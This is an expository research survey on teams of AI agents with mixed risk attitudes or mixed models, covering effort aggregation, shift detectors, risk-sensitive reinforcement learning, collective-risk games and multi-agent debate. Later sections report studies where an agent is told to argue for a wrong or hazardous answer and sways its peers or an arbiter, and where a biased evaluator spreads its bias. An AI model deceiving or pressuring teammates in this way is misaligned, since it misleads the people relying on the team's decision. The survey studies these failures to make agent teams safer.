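The answer depends largely on whether a task rewards equal or unequal effort. Suppose two agents together put one unit of effort into a task. The inner aggregator is Schur-convex if the score is higher when one agent does all the work, and Schur-concave if it is higher when they share the work equally. Taking the maximum effort is Schur-convex, since the score is 1 when one agent does everything and ½ when each does half. Taking the minimum is Schur-concave, since the scores are then 0 and ½. The average is both, because it depends only on total effort.

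If the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, agents that can divide their effort freely gain nothing from being different. Any mixed allocation can be replaced by one in which every agent puts the team's average effort into each task. The total effort on each task stays the same, and spreading it more equally across agents cannot lower any task's score. If the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and a higher score on any task always raises the reward, a team of different agents can get a higher reward than the best team of identical agents, unless that identical team would put everyone on the same task.

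The table gives the gains for two agents and two tasks. The first figure applies when agents can divide their effort between the tasks, and the second when each agent must choose one.

| Score for each task | Reward is the worst score | Reward is the average score | Reward is the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average effort | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
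| Maximum effort | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |

Differences between agents help most when each task needs only one committed agent and the team must not neglect any task. In a simulated game of tag, for example, two chasers did much better with different strategies when the team earned a reward only for catching both targets. When a task required all agents to do the same thing, agents with separate neural networks sometimes did worse than agents sharing one, because they took longer to learn to coordinate.

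The theorem is about effort rather than risk, so applying it to safety goes beyond what it proves. Spotting a danger is usually a best-member task, because one agent that notices a malicious file can warn all the others. If there are several dangers and the team is only as safe as the one it watches least, the job matches the bottom-left cell of the table. It then makes sense for one agent to look for data leaks, another for destructive commands and a third for overspending. These agents examine different things but can all have the same attitude to risk.

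Avoiding accidents is usually a worst-member task. If several agents can each delete the database, the team is only as safe as the most reckless of them. Making one agent more cautious doesn't reduce the risk from the others, so mixing risk attitudes is a poor choice here. Some jobs involve both kinds of task. For these, a team could use agents with varied risk attitudes to search for dangers, but hold every agent that can act to the same strict standard.

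### Switching to a cautious agent

A designer could also put a neutral agent in control normally and have a cautious one take over when a detector signals a distribution shift. In principle this avoids the drawbacks of constant caution, but the detector would have to be very reliable.

The earlier offer was a choice between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the chance of winning falls to 20%, switching to the cautious agent gains an average of $25 per offer, while switching on a false alarm loses an average of $5. Suppose 1% of offers come from the shifted conditions and the detector catches 80% of those. Switching then raises the average payout only if fewer than about 4% of normal offers trigger false alarms. Even at that rate, roughly five out of six alarms would be false. An owner who particularly fears getting nothing could accept more false alarms.

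The detector must also identify whether the odds have improved or worsened, since caution loses money when they improve. But a detector that could estimate the new odds could pass them to the neutral agent. A separate cautious agent is therefore most useful when the detector can detect a problem but can't identify it.

Mild caution may not be enough at that point. When the shift made every estimate 2 points too high, three cautious agents would still take the harmful action 50% of the time under majority vote and 12.5% of the time if they all had to agree. A safer fallback would be to refuse all risky actions until someone had found the problem.

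The detector also needs evidence undistorted by the shift. If it relies on the same inflated estimates as the agents, it will detect nothing unusual. Extra detectors help less if they share sources, and their reports become harder to combine. Sanjari and colleagues note that no general, computationally practical method finds the best reporting rules when sensors' observations depend on one another.

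Actual outcomes are a better guide, but they take time to collect. A monitor could count the wins in the last 20 gambles and raise an alarm at five or fewer. It would catch a fall in the chance of winning from 50% to 20% about 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2%. But by the time it had 20 results from the new conditions, the neutral agent would have earned on average $500 less than if it had taken the sure money each time. If one bad action could empty the account, the monitor would be useless, and the designer should always require the cautious agent's approval for such actions.

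Switching doesn't necessarily require two different agents. In one experiment from *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, agents that shared a single neural network learned to pursue different goals once they could sense one another, and the advantage of separate networks shrank. Similarly, a single model could raise its own threshold when it receives an alarm. But a designer can test a separate cautious agent in advance and keep it away from whatever misled the first one.

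Switching back to the neutral agent is hard because, while the cautious agent is in control and declining every gamble, the monitor has no new wins or losses to show whether the odds have recovered. The designer has to allow occasional small test gambles or ask a person to decide when the neutral agent can resume control.

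## Learning agents trained with different risk levels

The decision rules in the last section combined agents whose thresholds stayed fixed. Agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) also adapt to one another, so making one agent cautious changes what the others learn. The fourth premise of the argument for mixing is that the mix gains at least as much as it loses through reduced cooperation. Training against opponents with varied risk attitudes seems to help a little in competitive games, though less than the headline results suggest. Differences in risk attitude tend to make it harder for agents to work together in cooperative games.

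### Training against varied opponents

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. It can become very good at beating its own style but still lose to an opponent that plays differently. Population-based training addresses this by training several agents side by side. When one agent falls well behind, it copies the network and settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly at random. Good settings spread during a single training run, so the designer doesn't have to find them in advance.

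Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, made risk attitude one of these settings. A learning agent keeps an estimate, V, of the reward it can expect from each situation. After each step, it compares that estimate with what happened. The difference, δ, is positive for a good surprise and negative for a bad one. An ordinary learner gives both the same weight, but here good surprises have a weight of t and bad ones a weight of 1 − t:

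change in V = 2α × average of [t × max(δ, 0) + (1 − t) × min(δ, 0)]

The constant α sets the size of each step. The estimate V stops moving when the weighted good and bad surprises balance. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, they balance when t(100 − V) = (1 − t)V, so V = 100t. An agent with t = 0.2 values the gamble at $20, a neutral agent with t = 0.5 values it at $50, and a bold agent with t = 0.8 values it at $80. Unlike the exponential formula, this rule makes an agent equally cautious at any stakes, so the agent with t = 0.2 would value an even chance of $100 million at $20 million.

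In a gamble with two outcomes, the weights have the same effect as changing the odds. Setting t to 0.2 divides the odds of winning by four, so an agent with a 50% chance of winning behaves like a risk-neutral agent that thinks it has a 20% chance. Unlike a pessimistic prior, this pessimism doesn't fade with experience.

To see how t affects behaviour, Jiang and colleagues trained nine agents, with t from 0.1 to 0.9, on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had 25 steps to reach a flag worth 1 point, and lost a point for every step in water. Half the time, a strong wind pushed it in a random direction. The nine settings produced only three routes. Agents with t from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest path, well away from the water, those from 0.5 to 0.7 took a middle path, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 took the shortest, along the water's edge. The agent at 0.1 was so cautious that it sometimes never reached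 the flag. A designer who set one agent to 0.5 and another to 0.7 would therefore have seen both take the same route.

The main experiments used two competitive games, a simple form of volleyball and a wrestling match between two simulated four-legged robots called ants. Five agents started with t at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and played against randomly chosen current and past versions of one another. Their results determined their Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. When an agent's rating fell 500 points behind another's in volleyball, or 250 in wrestling, it copied the better agent and then moved its new t up or down by as much as 0.2. Those gaps correspond to expected scores of about 5% and 19% against the better agent.

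After training, the researchers played the highest-rated agent 200 times against the best agent from each of several other methods. The table gives its win rate.

| How the opponent trained | Volleyball | Wrestling |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 64% | 67% |
| A population with no differences in risk attitude | 56% | 63% |
| A population rewarded for unpredictable actions (MEP) | 64% | 58% |
| A population rewarded for different sequences of play (TrajeDi) | 59% | 63% |
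| A population rewarded for different actions (DvD) | 48% | 54% |
| A population with different bonuses and penalties (RR) | 60% | 56% |
| Best responses to a calculated mix of past strategies (PSRO) | 53% | 53% |

Two equally good players would often score between 43% and 57% over 200 games, so six of these 14 results are compatible with a tie. One of the six is the volleyball result against the population with no differences in risk attitude, which is the most direct test of whether the differences helped. Each method was also represented by the best of only three training runs. The 63% wrestling result against that population is better evidence that varied attitudes improved training.

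The link between diversity and strength is also weak. Jiang and colleagues compared how the members of each population behaved at the start of a game. Their own agents behaved differently from one another, while those trained by DvD showed no sign of diversity. DvD's best agent was still competitive in both games.

### Whether the mix survives the copying

By the end of training, t had settled between 0.3 and 0.7 in volleyball and between 0.2 and 0.4 in wrestling. The volleyball population still had both cautious and bold members, but every member of the wrestling population had become cautious enough to take the sure $45 over the 50% chance of $100.

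Jiang and colleagues trained single agents at fixed risk settings and played them against one another in the two games. In wrestling, the more cautious agents won consistently. A cautious ant spread its legs and held its ground, while a bold one kept attacking. In volleyball, no setting won consistently. The agent at 0.4 beat the one at 0.2 in 97% of games, but the agent at 0.6 only tied with each of them.

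Copying therefore preserves a mix of risk levels where the game already rewards one. A designer who wants a mixed team as insurance has to keep the bold or cautious member even while it is of no use. An Elo rating doesn't measure how good an agent would be at a game that nobody has played yet. If a rule change favoured attackers, the wrestling population would have no bold members left, although further random changes to t might eventually bring some back.

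Freezing the settings prevents this, and it barely reduced performance in these tests. A population that kept its original values of t throughout training was about even with the copying population in both games. In volleyball, the frozen population's best agent beat six of the nine fixed-setting agents by wider margins than the copying population's best agent did. But it won only 36% of games against the agent at t = 0.8, while the copying population's best agent had no comparably weak result.

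The comparison least favorable to mixing is with a single cautious agent. An agent with t = 0.1, trained only by self-play, won 50% of its wrestling games and 47% of its volleyball games against the best agent from the copying population. Both results are compatible with a tie, so training one agent that stayed cautious throughout worked about as well as training a population with varied risk attitudes. This doesn't show that caution is generally enough, because the best agent from the frozen population beat the same cautious agent in 78% of volleyball games.

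Some members of a mix can also learn badly without anyone noticing. Researchers often measure learning by regret, the gap between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned given how the others played. With several agents, they usually record the largest gap in each round. Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this measure breaks down when agents have different risk attitudes. The regret one should expect from a good algorithm grows with the factor

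(e^(|b|H) − 1)/(|b|H)

where b is the agent's risk setting, positive for bold agents and negative for cautious ones, and H is the number of steps in the task. In a ten-step task, the factor is 1.7 for an agent with b = −0.1 and 29 for one with b = −0.5. An algorithm could therefore leave the mildly cautious agent with 17 times more regret than necessary and still look nearly optimal. Fei and Xu's remedy is to divide each agent's regret by its own factor before comparing them.

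### Training partners and teammates

Jiang and colleagues used the mix of risk attitudes only to train their agents. They picked one agent from each population for the final matches, so their results don't show how five agents with different attitudes would perform as a team. Designers of a team of AI agents could also use the mix only in training, by giving every agent the same attitude but training them against simulated customers, traders or attackers with many different ones.

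Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested teams whose members behaved differently. In their uniform teams, all agents shared one neural network, so agents that observed the same thing would act the same way. In their diverse teams, each agent added its own adjustments to a shared network, and in some experiments the researchers controlled the size of those adjustments. The agents differed in learned behaviour, but all pursued the same reward.

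One experiment came close to the situation mixed teams are meant for. Two agents of different sizes, joined by a link, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first either agent fitted through either gap, and both the diverse and the uniform team learned the task. When the researchers narrowed one gap so that the larger agent no longer fitted, both teams fell to about 50% success. Over the next 600 rounds of training, the diverse team learned to send the larger agent through the wider gap, but the uniform team did not. The researchers then widened the gap for 200 rounds and narrowed it again. The diverse team kept succeeding, while the uniform team failed as before.

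This is good evidence that different members can help a team learn from a disruption and remember the solution. But the diverse team did as badly as the uniform one when the gap first narrowed, and it needed 36 million frames of simulated experience to recover. Learning from a failure comes too late if the first one empties an account. Many deployed agents also do not retrain on their experience.

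In another test, diversity helped immediately. Bettini and colleagues trained five-a-side football teams with a large, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders and small, fast attackers. The players always started in the same formation during training, but after training they started in a line in random order. The diverse team's players kept to their roles. The uniform team had used starting positions to work out who should do what, so in the new line-up all its players followed the same strategy. Giving each agent its own lasting role made the team less dependent on starting positions, which could change.

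In two-a-side football without kicking, moderately diverse teams beat both less diverse and more diverse teams. In five-a-side with kicking, players on teams with no limit on diversity became so different from one another that they failed to learn the game. Football suits different roles under the curvature test in the last section, because one player can guard the goal while the others attack, but these players had no reason to differ in how they valued a gamble.

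### When enough members must contribute

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group can avert a disaster if enough members pay into a common fund, but each member would rather let the others pay. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) used this game to study what happens when members face different risks.

The population had 200 agents, which played in random groups of six. Each agent could contribute 10% of its wealth or nothing. If fewer than three of the six contributed, each agent had a certain chance of losing 70% of its remaining wealth. That chance was r + d for half the population and r − d for the other half, so increasing d spread out the risks without changing their average. The agents knew only their own actions and payoffs, and gradually came to favour actions that had brought them higher payoffs.

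With r fixed at 50%, increasing the spread made groups fail more often. High-risk agents contributed more, but low-risk agents always reduced their contributions by a larger amount. Success fell most steeply at a spread of 50 percentage points, when half the agents faced certain loss if their group failed and half faced none. Even if every high-risk agent had always contributed, only about two-thirds of random groups of six would have had the three high-risk agents needed to succeed.

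A small spread, with d at 10 percentage points, made almost no difference when the average risk was 30% or more, but it lowered success when the average was 10%. The game's payoffs help explain this. An agent whose contribution would certainly save the group gains by contributing only if its own risk is above about 9%. At an average of 30%, the two halves face risks of 20% and 40%, so both have a reason to contribute. At an average of 10%, the low-risk half faces no risk and so has no reason to contribute.

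"Risk" here means either an agent's exposure to the disaster or the chance of disaster it believes it faces. Merhej and colleagues treat these as equivalent for predicting what agents do. Both are closer to a prior than to an attitude, but different attitudes could have a similar effect. Suppose a group is certain to miss its target and the true risk is 50%. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, a cautious agent with t = 0.4 would act as if the risk were 60%, and a bold agent with t = 0.6 would act as if it were 40%, which is the same spread of 10 percentage points. Merhej and colleagues suggest aligning perceptions of risk, for instance through education, but more information would not remove a difference in attitude.

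Caution would not always make agents contribute, either. Moderate caution can support a joint effort, but an extremely cautious agent plans for the worst and assumes that its group will fail and disaster will strike. It would then keep 27% of its wealth if it had contributed and 30% if it had not, so it does not contribute, which can undermine the effort.

Language models in this game hardly respond to the risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models played in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, a catastrophe might destroy everything its members had kept. The group does best by contributing nothing when the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, and exactly 120 when it is higher. Four of the five models tested contributed about 20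 units per player at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, which neither a risk attitude nor concern for the others can explain.

Agents with habits like these can still fail when they are grouped together. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met the target in every game by contributing 2 per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still meet the target with Qwen as a member, because they tended to contribute slightly more than they had to. A mixed team therefore needs to contribute a little more than the target requires, which costs money even when every agent does its part.

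Copying the best performers can make this problem worse. Group members share the same fund and chance of catastrophe, so those who contribute less end up richer on average, unless catastrophe is certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tended to copy whichever model earned more. At 90% risk, the models favoured by copying met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, copying instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A designer who uses population-based training on a small cooperative team should score the team as a whole rather than each member.

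### Caution in the stag hunt

In Merhej and colleagues' game, the danger lay mainly in doing nothing, but in a stag hunt the risky choice is to join in. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. In *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026), each hunter gets 5 for a shared stag and 2 for a hare, and loses 5 for hunting the stag alone.

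If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, joining in yields an average payoff of 5q − 5(1 − q). A risk-neutral agent should therefore join only if q is at least 70%. The exponential formula gives the thresholds for other risk attitudes.

| Agent | a | Chance that the partner joins in must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | 80% |
| Neutral | 0 | 70% |
| Bold | −0.1 | 59% |

Suppose agents that mean to hunt the stag hunt a hare by mistake 25% of the time, so each sees its partner hunt the stag 75% of the time. Two neutral or two bold agents keep trying for the stag and average about 2.4 each, including mistakes. Two cautious agents both switch to hares and get 2 each.

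A mixed pair would be expected to do worse than two cautious agents or two bold ones. The cautious agent gives up on the stag first. The bold agent keeps hunting it alone, losing 5 each time, until it notices that its partner has stopped and settles for a hare as well. The pair ends up where two cautious agents would have, but with extra losses along the way. In effect, the more cautious agent can block any action that needs both of them.

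The same thing can happen when the joint action is the safe one. Suppose one agent manages a shop's order database and another its payment system. After a fault, restoring both from the same backup fixes the problem, but restoring only one leaves customers charged for orders that no longer exist. If each agent doubts that the other will act, caution will lead both to leave the fault alone while losses grow. Making them more cautious would only mean that each had to be surer of the other before acting. A designer could avoid the dilemma by letting one agent restore both systems, or by using software that restores both or neither.

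Experiments support the claim that caution can undermine cooperation, but the most striking figures are hard to interpret. Ganguly and colleagues trained learners against a partner whose strategy changed at random at every step. With extra noise, the learner they call risk-seeking hunted the stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for an ordinary learner and about 10% for the one they call risk-averse. But the setting they varied changes how strongly the agent learns from its stag hunts, not how it values payoffs. They also use the setting's sign inconsistently, so the value labelled risk-seeking in this experiment means risk-averse elsewhere in the paper.

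The paper's description of the partner raises another doubt. If the partner's random strategies are symmetric, it hunts the stag about half the time. Joining the hunt would then yield an average reward of 0, while catching a hare yields 2, so the learner that cooperated most often would have been making the worse choice. Persistence is valuable when a willing partner sometimes fails to cooperate, but it reduces the learner's reward when the partner is this unreliable.

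A separate test in the same paper gave a less dramatic result. When partners acted at random 40% of the time, cautious learners ended up cooperating about half the time, while neutral and bold learners did so more than 90% of the time. Caution reduced cooperation, but boldness had no clear advantage over neutrality. Ganguly and colleagues did not test pairs with different risk attitudes, so the prediction for a mixed pair is based only on the thresholds.

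Boldness can also help two agents find the best joint plan while they are still learning. Learning agents often try random actions, which makes ambitious plans look worse than they are. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two agents with the same reward each chose a position from 1 to 4. They did best if both chose 2, but lost 10 if one strayed to a neighbouring position. Both choosing 4 was worth less but left more room for error. Neutral learners mostly settled on 4, while learners that valued outcomes with a bold version of the exponential formula settled on 2. On a harder task, keeping a ball centred on a shared table, the best bold setting scored 169.2 and a neutral learner scored 167.1. With ten runs of each, that gap could be due to chance.

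This boldness concerns the agents' own random choices. It disappears in use if the trained agents stop exploring and always act the same way in a given situation. Having both agents optimistic at the same time also helps, which is a reason for a shared attitude during training rather than a mixed one.

Caution about partners is also useful when those partners are unfamiliar. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained cautious agents on a stag hunt and on Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. These agents were competitive with conventionally trained agents when playing with their training partners, and did much better with new ones. The training method also makes agents respond smoothly to small changes in their estimates instead of switching abruptly, so caution may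 not explain all of the improvement.

Gonzales and colleagues distinguish the risk that other agents will behave unexpectedly from the risk that the environment will. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method, DRIMA, that sets an agent's attitude to each risk separately. With such a method, the agents restoring the shop's systems could all trust one another to act but remain cautious about whether the backup is sound. Each agent would then have two risk attitudes, but every agent on the team could still have the same two.

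## Debate between different language models

Language models can change one another in a single conversation, whereas the learning agents in the last section did so over long periods of training. If a cautious agent reads two confident arguments for running a script and then agrees to run it, the team makes its decision without a cautious agent. Most of the evidence on whether agents stay different after they talk comes from multi-agent debate, a procedure in which language models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote or submit their answers to a judge. The agents in these studies usually differ in the model they run on, not in their attitude to risk, so the results apply only indirectly to teams with mixed risk attitudes.

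### Debate and the fair control

In a typical debate, three agents first answer a question separately. In the second round, each agent receives the other two answers and the reasoning behind them, then keeps or changes its own. A third round repeats this, and the most common final answer becomes the team's. Because the debate uses nine answers in total, the fair control is a vote among nine independent answers rather than a single answer from one agent.

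Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate and voting on 23 small open models from eleven developers. Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on school maths problems, 6.6 on academic multiple-choice questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Voting on nine independent answers did about as well on the first two and 2.3 points better on the third. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as voting, because agents had to keep rereading each other's answers.

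Debate initially scored an average of 1.84 points below voting. Some models reasoned at such length that the transcript filled their context window, so they returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced the gap to 0.06 points. Other studies could have the same fault if nobody checked for it.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on text questions, the simplest form of debate beat a vote among five answers by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of five models. The debate used six answers, however. So when all the agents run on one model, debate improves little on a vote. Agents that run on different models might have more to tell each other.

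### Mixed teams and their best member

Li and colleagues also built teams of three from different small models and compared them with teams that used only the worst or only the best of those models. They used three forms of debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and form of debate | Worst uniform team | Mixed team | Best uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, plain debate | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
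| Text, agents take opposite sides | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text, agents reason by different methods | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images, plain debate | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images, agents take opposite sides | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images, agents reason by different methods | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed team clearly beat the best uniform team only once, but it always closed at least 80% of the gap between the worst uniform team and the best. Mixing therefore looks like decent protection against picking a bad model when a designer doesn't know which is best. A designer who can test the models on the actual task should use the best one. After a distribution shift, those tests might no longer identify the right model, which would make mixing more valuable, but the study didn't test this.

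Requiring agents to object whatever the evidence shows is a poor substitute for letting them object when they have a reason. Teams whose agents had to take opposite sides scored lowest in nearly every comparison in the table. With one small Llama model, this form of debate averaged 38.2% on text questions, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer from the same model.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports results that look worse for mixing. It tested teams of ten agents over three rounds, on maths problems with awkwardly large numbers and on hard multiple-choice questions. In the control, agents revised their answers the same number of times but saw only their own earlier work. Each mixed team had five copies of each of two small models. The table again gives the percentage correct, and the uniform figure is for whichever of the two models did better.

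| Team and task | Mixed, debating | Best uniform, debating | Mixed, revising alone | Best uniform, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, maths | 33.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen and Llama, multiple choice | 48.3 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama and Ministral, maths | 62.0 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama and Ministral, multiple choice | 48.0 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 65.3 |

The mixed team did worse in six of the eight comparisons. Half of the eight involved no conversation between team members, and the mixed team lost most of those too. In the top row, the mixed team was 25 points behind with debate and 26 points behind without it, so debate can't be the main cause of the gap.

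The top row may not be a fair comparison. Before any discussion, at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team had the right answer on 19.3% of the maths problems, compared with 39.7% for the uniform Qwen team and 45.3% for the uniform Llama team. Having five copies of each model instead of ten would lower this share, but hardly by half, so something else about the runs probably differed. The multiple-choice rows show no such discrepancy for Qwen, and there the mixed teams were still 12 to 14 points behind when debating.

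The exception in the third row is interesting because conversation seems to have helped. The Llama and Ministral team scored 62.0% when debating and only 50.0% when its members revised alone. Its uniform rivals were unusually weak at debate. Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their copies' reasoning, which dragged the uniform Ministral team down to 20.7%. Llama agents abandoned right answers only 11% of the time. Perhaps the Llama members gave the team enough stability to keep Ministral's good answers, in which case the mix repaired a fault peculiar to one model. The advantage vanished on multiple-choice questions, and the samples were small. (The paper describes single runs of 100 questions, which could not produce a score of 33.7%, so it is unclear how many runs there were.)

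Ferreira and colleagues provide the better test, because they compared each mixed team with a vote among the same models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The difference was small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a second set of problems gave nearly the same result. The choice of models mattered most, with teams of three strong models averaging 93.7% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%.

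Using different models still helped. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more. In those cases, debate beat the best member by an average of 13.5 points, and a simple vote beat it by 16.4. The benefit came from the variety of the models' initial answers, and the team could get it by voting without any discussion.

### Personas and randomness

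Using different models is expensive, so designers often give copies of one model different personas instead. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and picked trios for each model that ranged from nearly identical to as different as possible. Debates between three nearly identical personas scored 4.3 points lower on school maths and 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions than debates without personas. Making the personas more different did not lower scores further, and on some tasks it recovered part of the loss.

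So playing any persona hurt performance. The drop was smaller in stronger models, and frontier models might show none. But a designer who uses a persona to make an agent cautious should check that the agent can still do its task, because a small model may get worse at judging the facts before its caution has any effect. More varied personas also produced no more disagreement in the first round, so giving agents different personas does not guarantee that they will have different opinions.

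The easiest way to vary answers is to raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Giving the independent answers different temperatures made no detectable difference to the vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna instead raised the temperature of a whole debating team. In the first round on the maths problems, the higher temperature lowered the average share of agents backing the most common answer from 58.4% to 49.5%. The gap had nearly disappeared by the end of the debate, when the share was 83.5% at the lower temperature and 82.5% at the higher one. Accuracy was about the same at both temperatures.

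### How differences disappear

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this convergence in teams that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. Each agent had its own role and gave a score with reasons, then saw the others' feedback or a summary before scoring again, for five rounds, so these were not classic debates.

They tracked three tendencies. Conformity means the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next. Polarization means the average score moves closer to one end of the scale. Inertia means the average moves less with each round, so the group becomes harder to shift. In this invented example, four reviewers rate a piece of code from 1 (not ready) to 5 (ready).

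| Round | Security | Speed | Correctness | Readability | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 0.19 |

All three tendencies are present. The variance falls, the average approaches 5, and the average moves by less each time, first by 0.5 and then by 0.25. If the team blocks code that receives any score below 3, the security reviewer blocks it in the first round, but by the second round nobody does.

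In the real experiments, variance fell by about half or more in most settings, and the last change in the average was less than a fifth as large as the first. Polarization was weaker, reaching at most half a point.

None of this is necessarily bad, since people who discuss the same evidence should end up closer together, and the code changed between rounds, so higher scores might have been deserved. More worryingly, although the coding teams cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, certain kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds in the code that reviewers considered ready. In the hiring teams, Ganesh and colleagues gave one evaluator biased instructions for two rounds and then removed the instructions. By then the other evaluators had picked up the bias, and it persisted. A reckless agent might similarly influence a team even after its owner has replaced it, though the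 experiment did not involve attitudes to risk.

Repeating the process with different random seeds changed the details but not the pattern, and mixing models within a team did not remove the problems either. The evidence on mixing models is limited, however, because only the hiring teams gave every evaluator a different model. The bias still spread in those teams. In the coding and paper-reviewing teams, the researchers assigned models by role, so the reviewers apparently all ran on one model while the agent that wrote the code or paper ran on another.

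Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they read 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer, but the final step did not select it.

### Pressure towards an unsafe choice

In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which the wrong answer was dangerous. They wrote 100 cases, each with a question and a set of documents, some giving safe advice and others hazardous advice. Agents debated what to do, then a separate model, the arbiter, read the documents and the debate and made a decision. The researchers varied who argued for the hazardous advice and how, but kept the documents in each case the same. The table shows how often the arbiter, a DeepSeek model, adopted the hazardous advice.

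| Support for the hazardous advice | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced debate among equals | 0% | 0% |
| One ordinary member | 1% | 0% |
| A member with a senior title | 14% | 86% |
| Members who sound certain, against hesitant opponents | 33% | 100% |
| A majority of members | 68% | 100% |

A model that read the documents without any debate never chose the hazardous advice. So the arbiter could recognise the danger, but a lopsided debate stopped it from doing so. Three other models behaved similarly. Adding more agents made the results worse, contrary to what a designer who added them for safety would expect.

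The last two rows matter most for a mixed team. If two of its three members are bold, or if boldness makes an agent sound more certain, the team may ignore the cautious member even when the evidence supports that member's view. However, the researchers assigned these positions and told some agents to advocate the hazardous option. The experiment therefore shows how an arbiter handles a one-sided debate, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary agents would have one.

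Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the arbiter first reached a judgment from the documents alone. It then read the debate with names, titles and expressions of certainty removed, and could change its judgment only if the debate provided new evidence. This cut the worst rate to 2% or less for all four models (one table in the paper gives 5%). Committing to a judgment first mattered most, since without that step the rate rose to 16%. Simply telling the arbiter to resist social pressure mostly produced answers in an unusable format.

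The remedy restores the arbiter's independence, but the arbiter made no unsafe choices when it worked alone. So these cases can't show whether the debate added anything useful.

### An honest outsider in a compromised team

The best evidence for mixing models in a conversation comes from teams with an untrustworthy member. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates among three agents on hard maths problems. They began with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, then replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The replacement was honest in some runs, but in others they told it to argue for a wrong answer.

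The two remaining Llama agents started at about 44% accuracy in every case. They finished at 42% with a third Llama, 71% with the honest newcomer, and 22% with the dishonest one. Differences between models can clearly survive long enough to correct mistakes, but the openness that allows this also lets a bad member do a lot of damage.

In a second experiment, one Llama agent was dishonest from the start. At least one honest agent ended up with a wrong answer on 30.8% of the problems that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. Replacing one honest Llama agent with gpt-oss-120b cut this rate to 6.1%. With GPT-4.1 agents, the same swap reduced the rate less, from 9.1% to 5.4%, and on a set of science problems the rate fell from 7.3% to 2.6%.

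It is unclear whether the newcomer helped because it was different. It may have been better at maths, and Nilayam and colleagues did not try an equally strong model from the Llama family. In the second experiment, they also counted the newcomer among the honest members, so its own reliability directly improved the score.

They calculate that adding a different model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is dishonest exceeds 98%. That figure depends heavily on the measure used, the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. This share was already 89% among the three Llamas, so it had little room to get worse. An honest newcomer raised the Llama agents' final accuracy by 29 points and a dishonest one lowered it by 20, which puts the break-even chance of dishonesty at about 59%. For a team of very small models, the same calculation gives 34%. An owner who minds losses more than missed gains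 should accept only a lower chance of dishonesty.

### When agreement is worth having

Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, measured how much of a team's initial disagreement remained after discussion, and varied which members had the most influence. Their agents ran on several families of open models. In teams that only mixed models and styles of reasoning, 35% of the disagreement remained, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2 points on three sets of questions.

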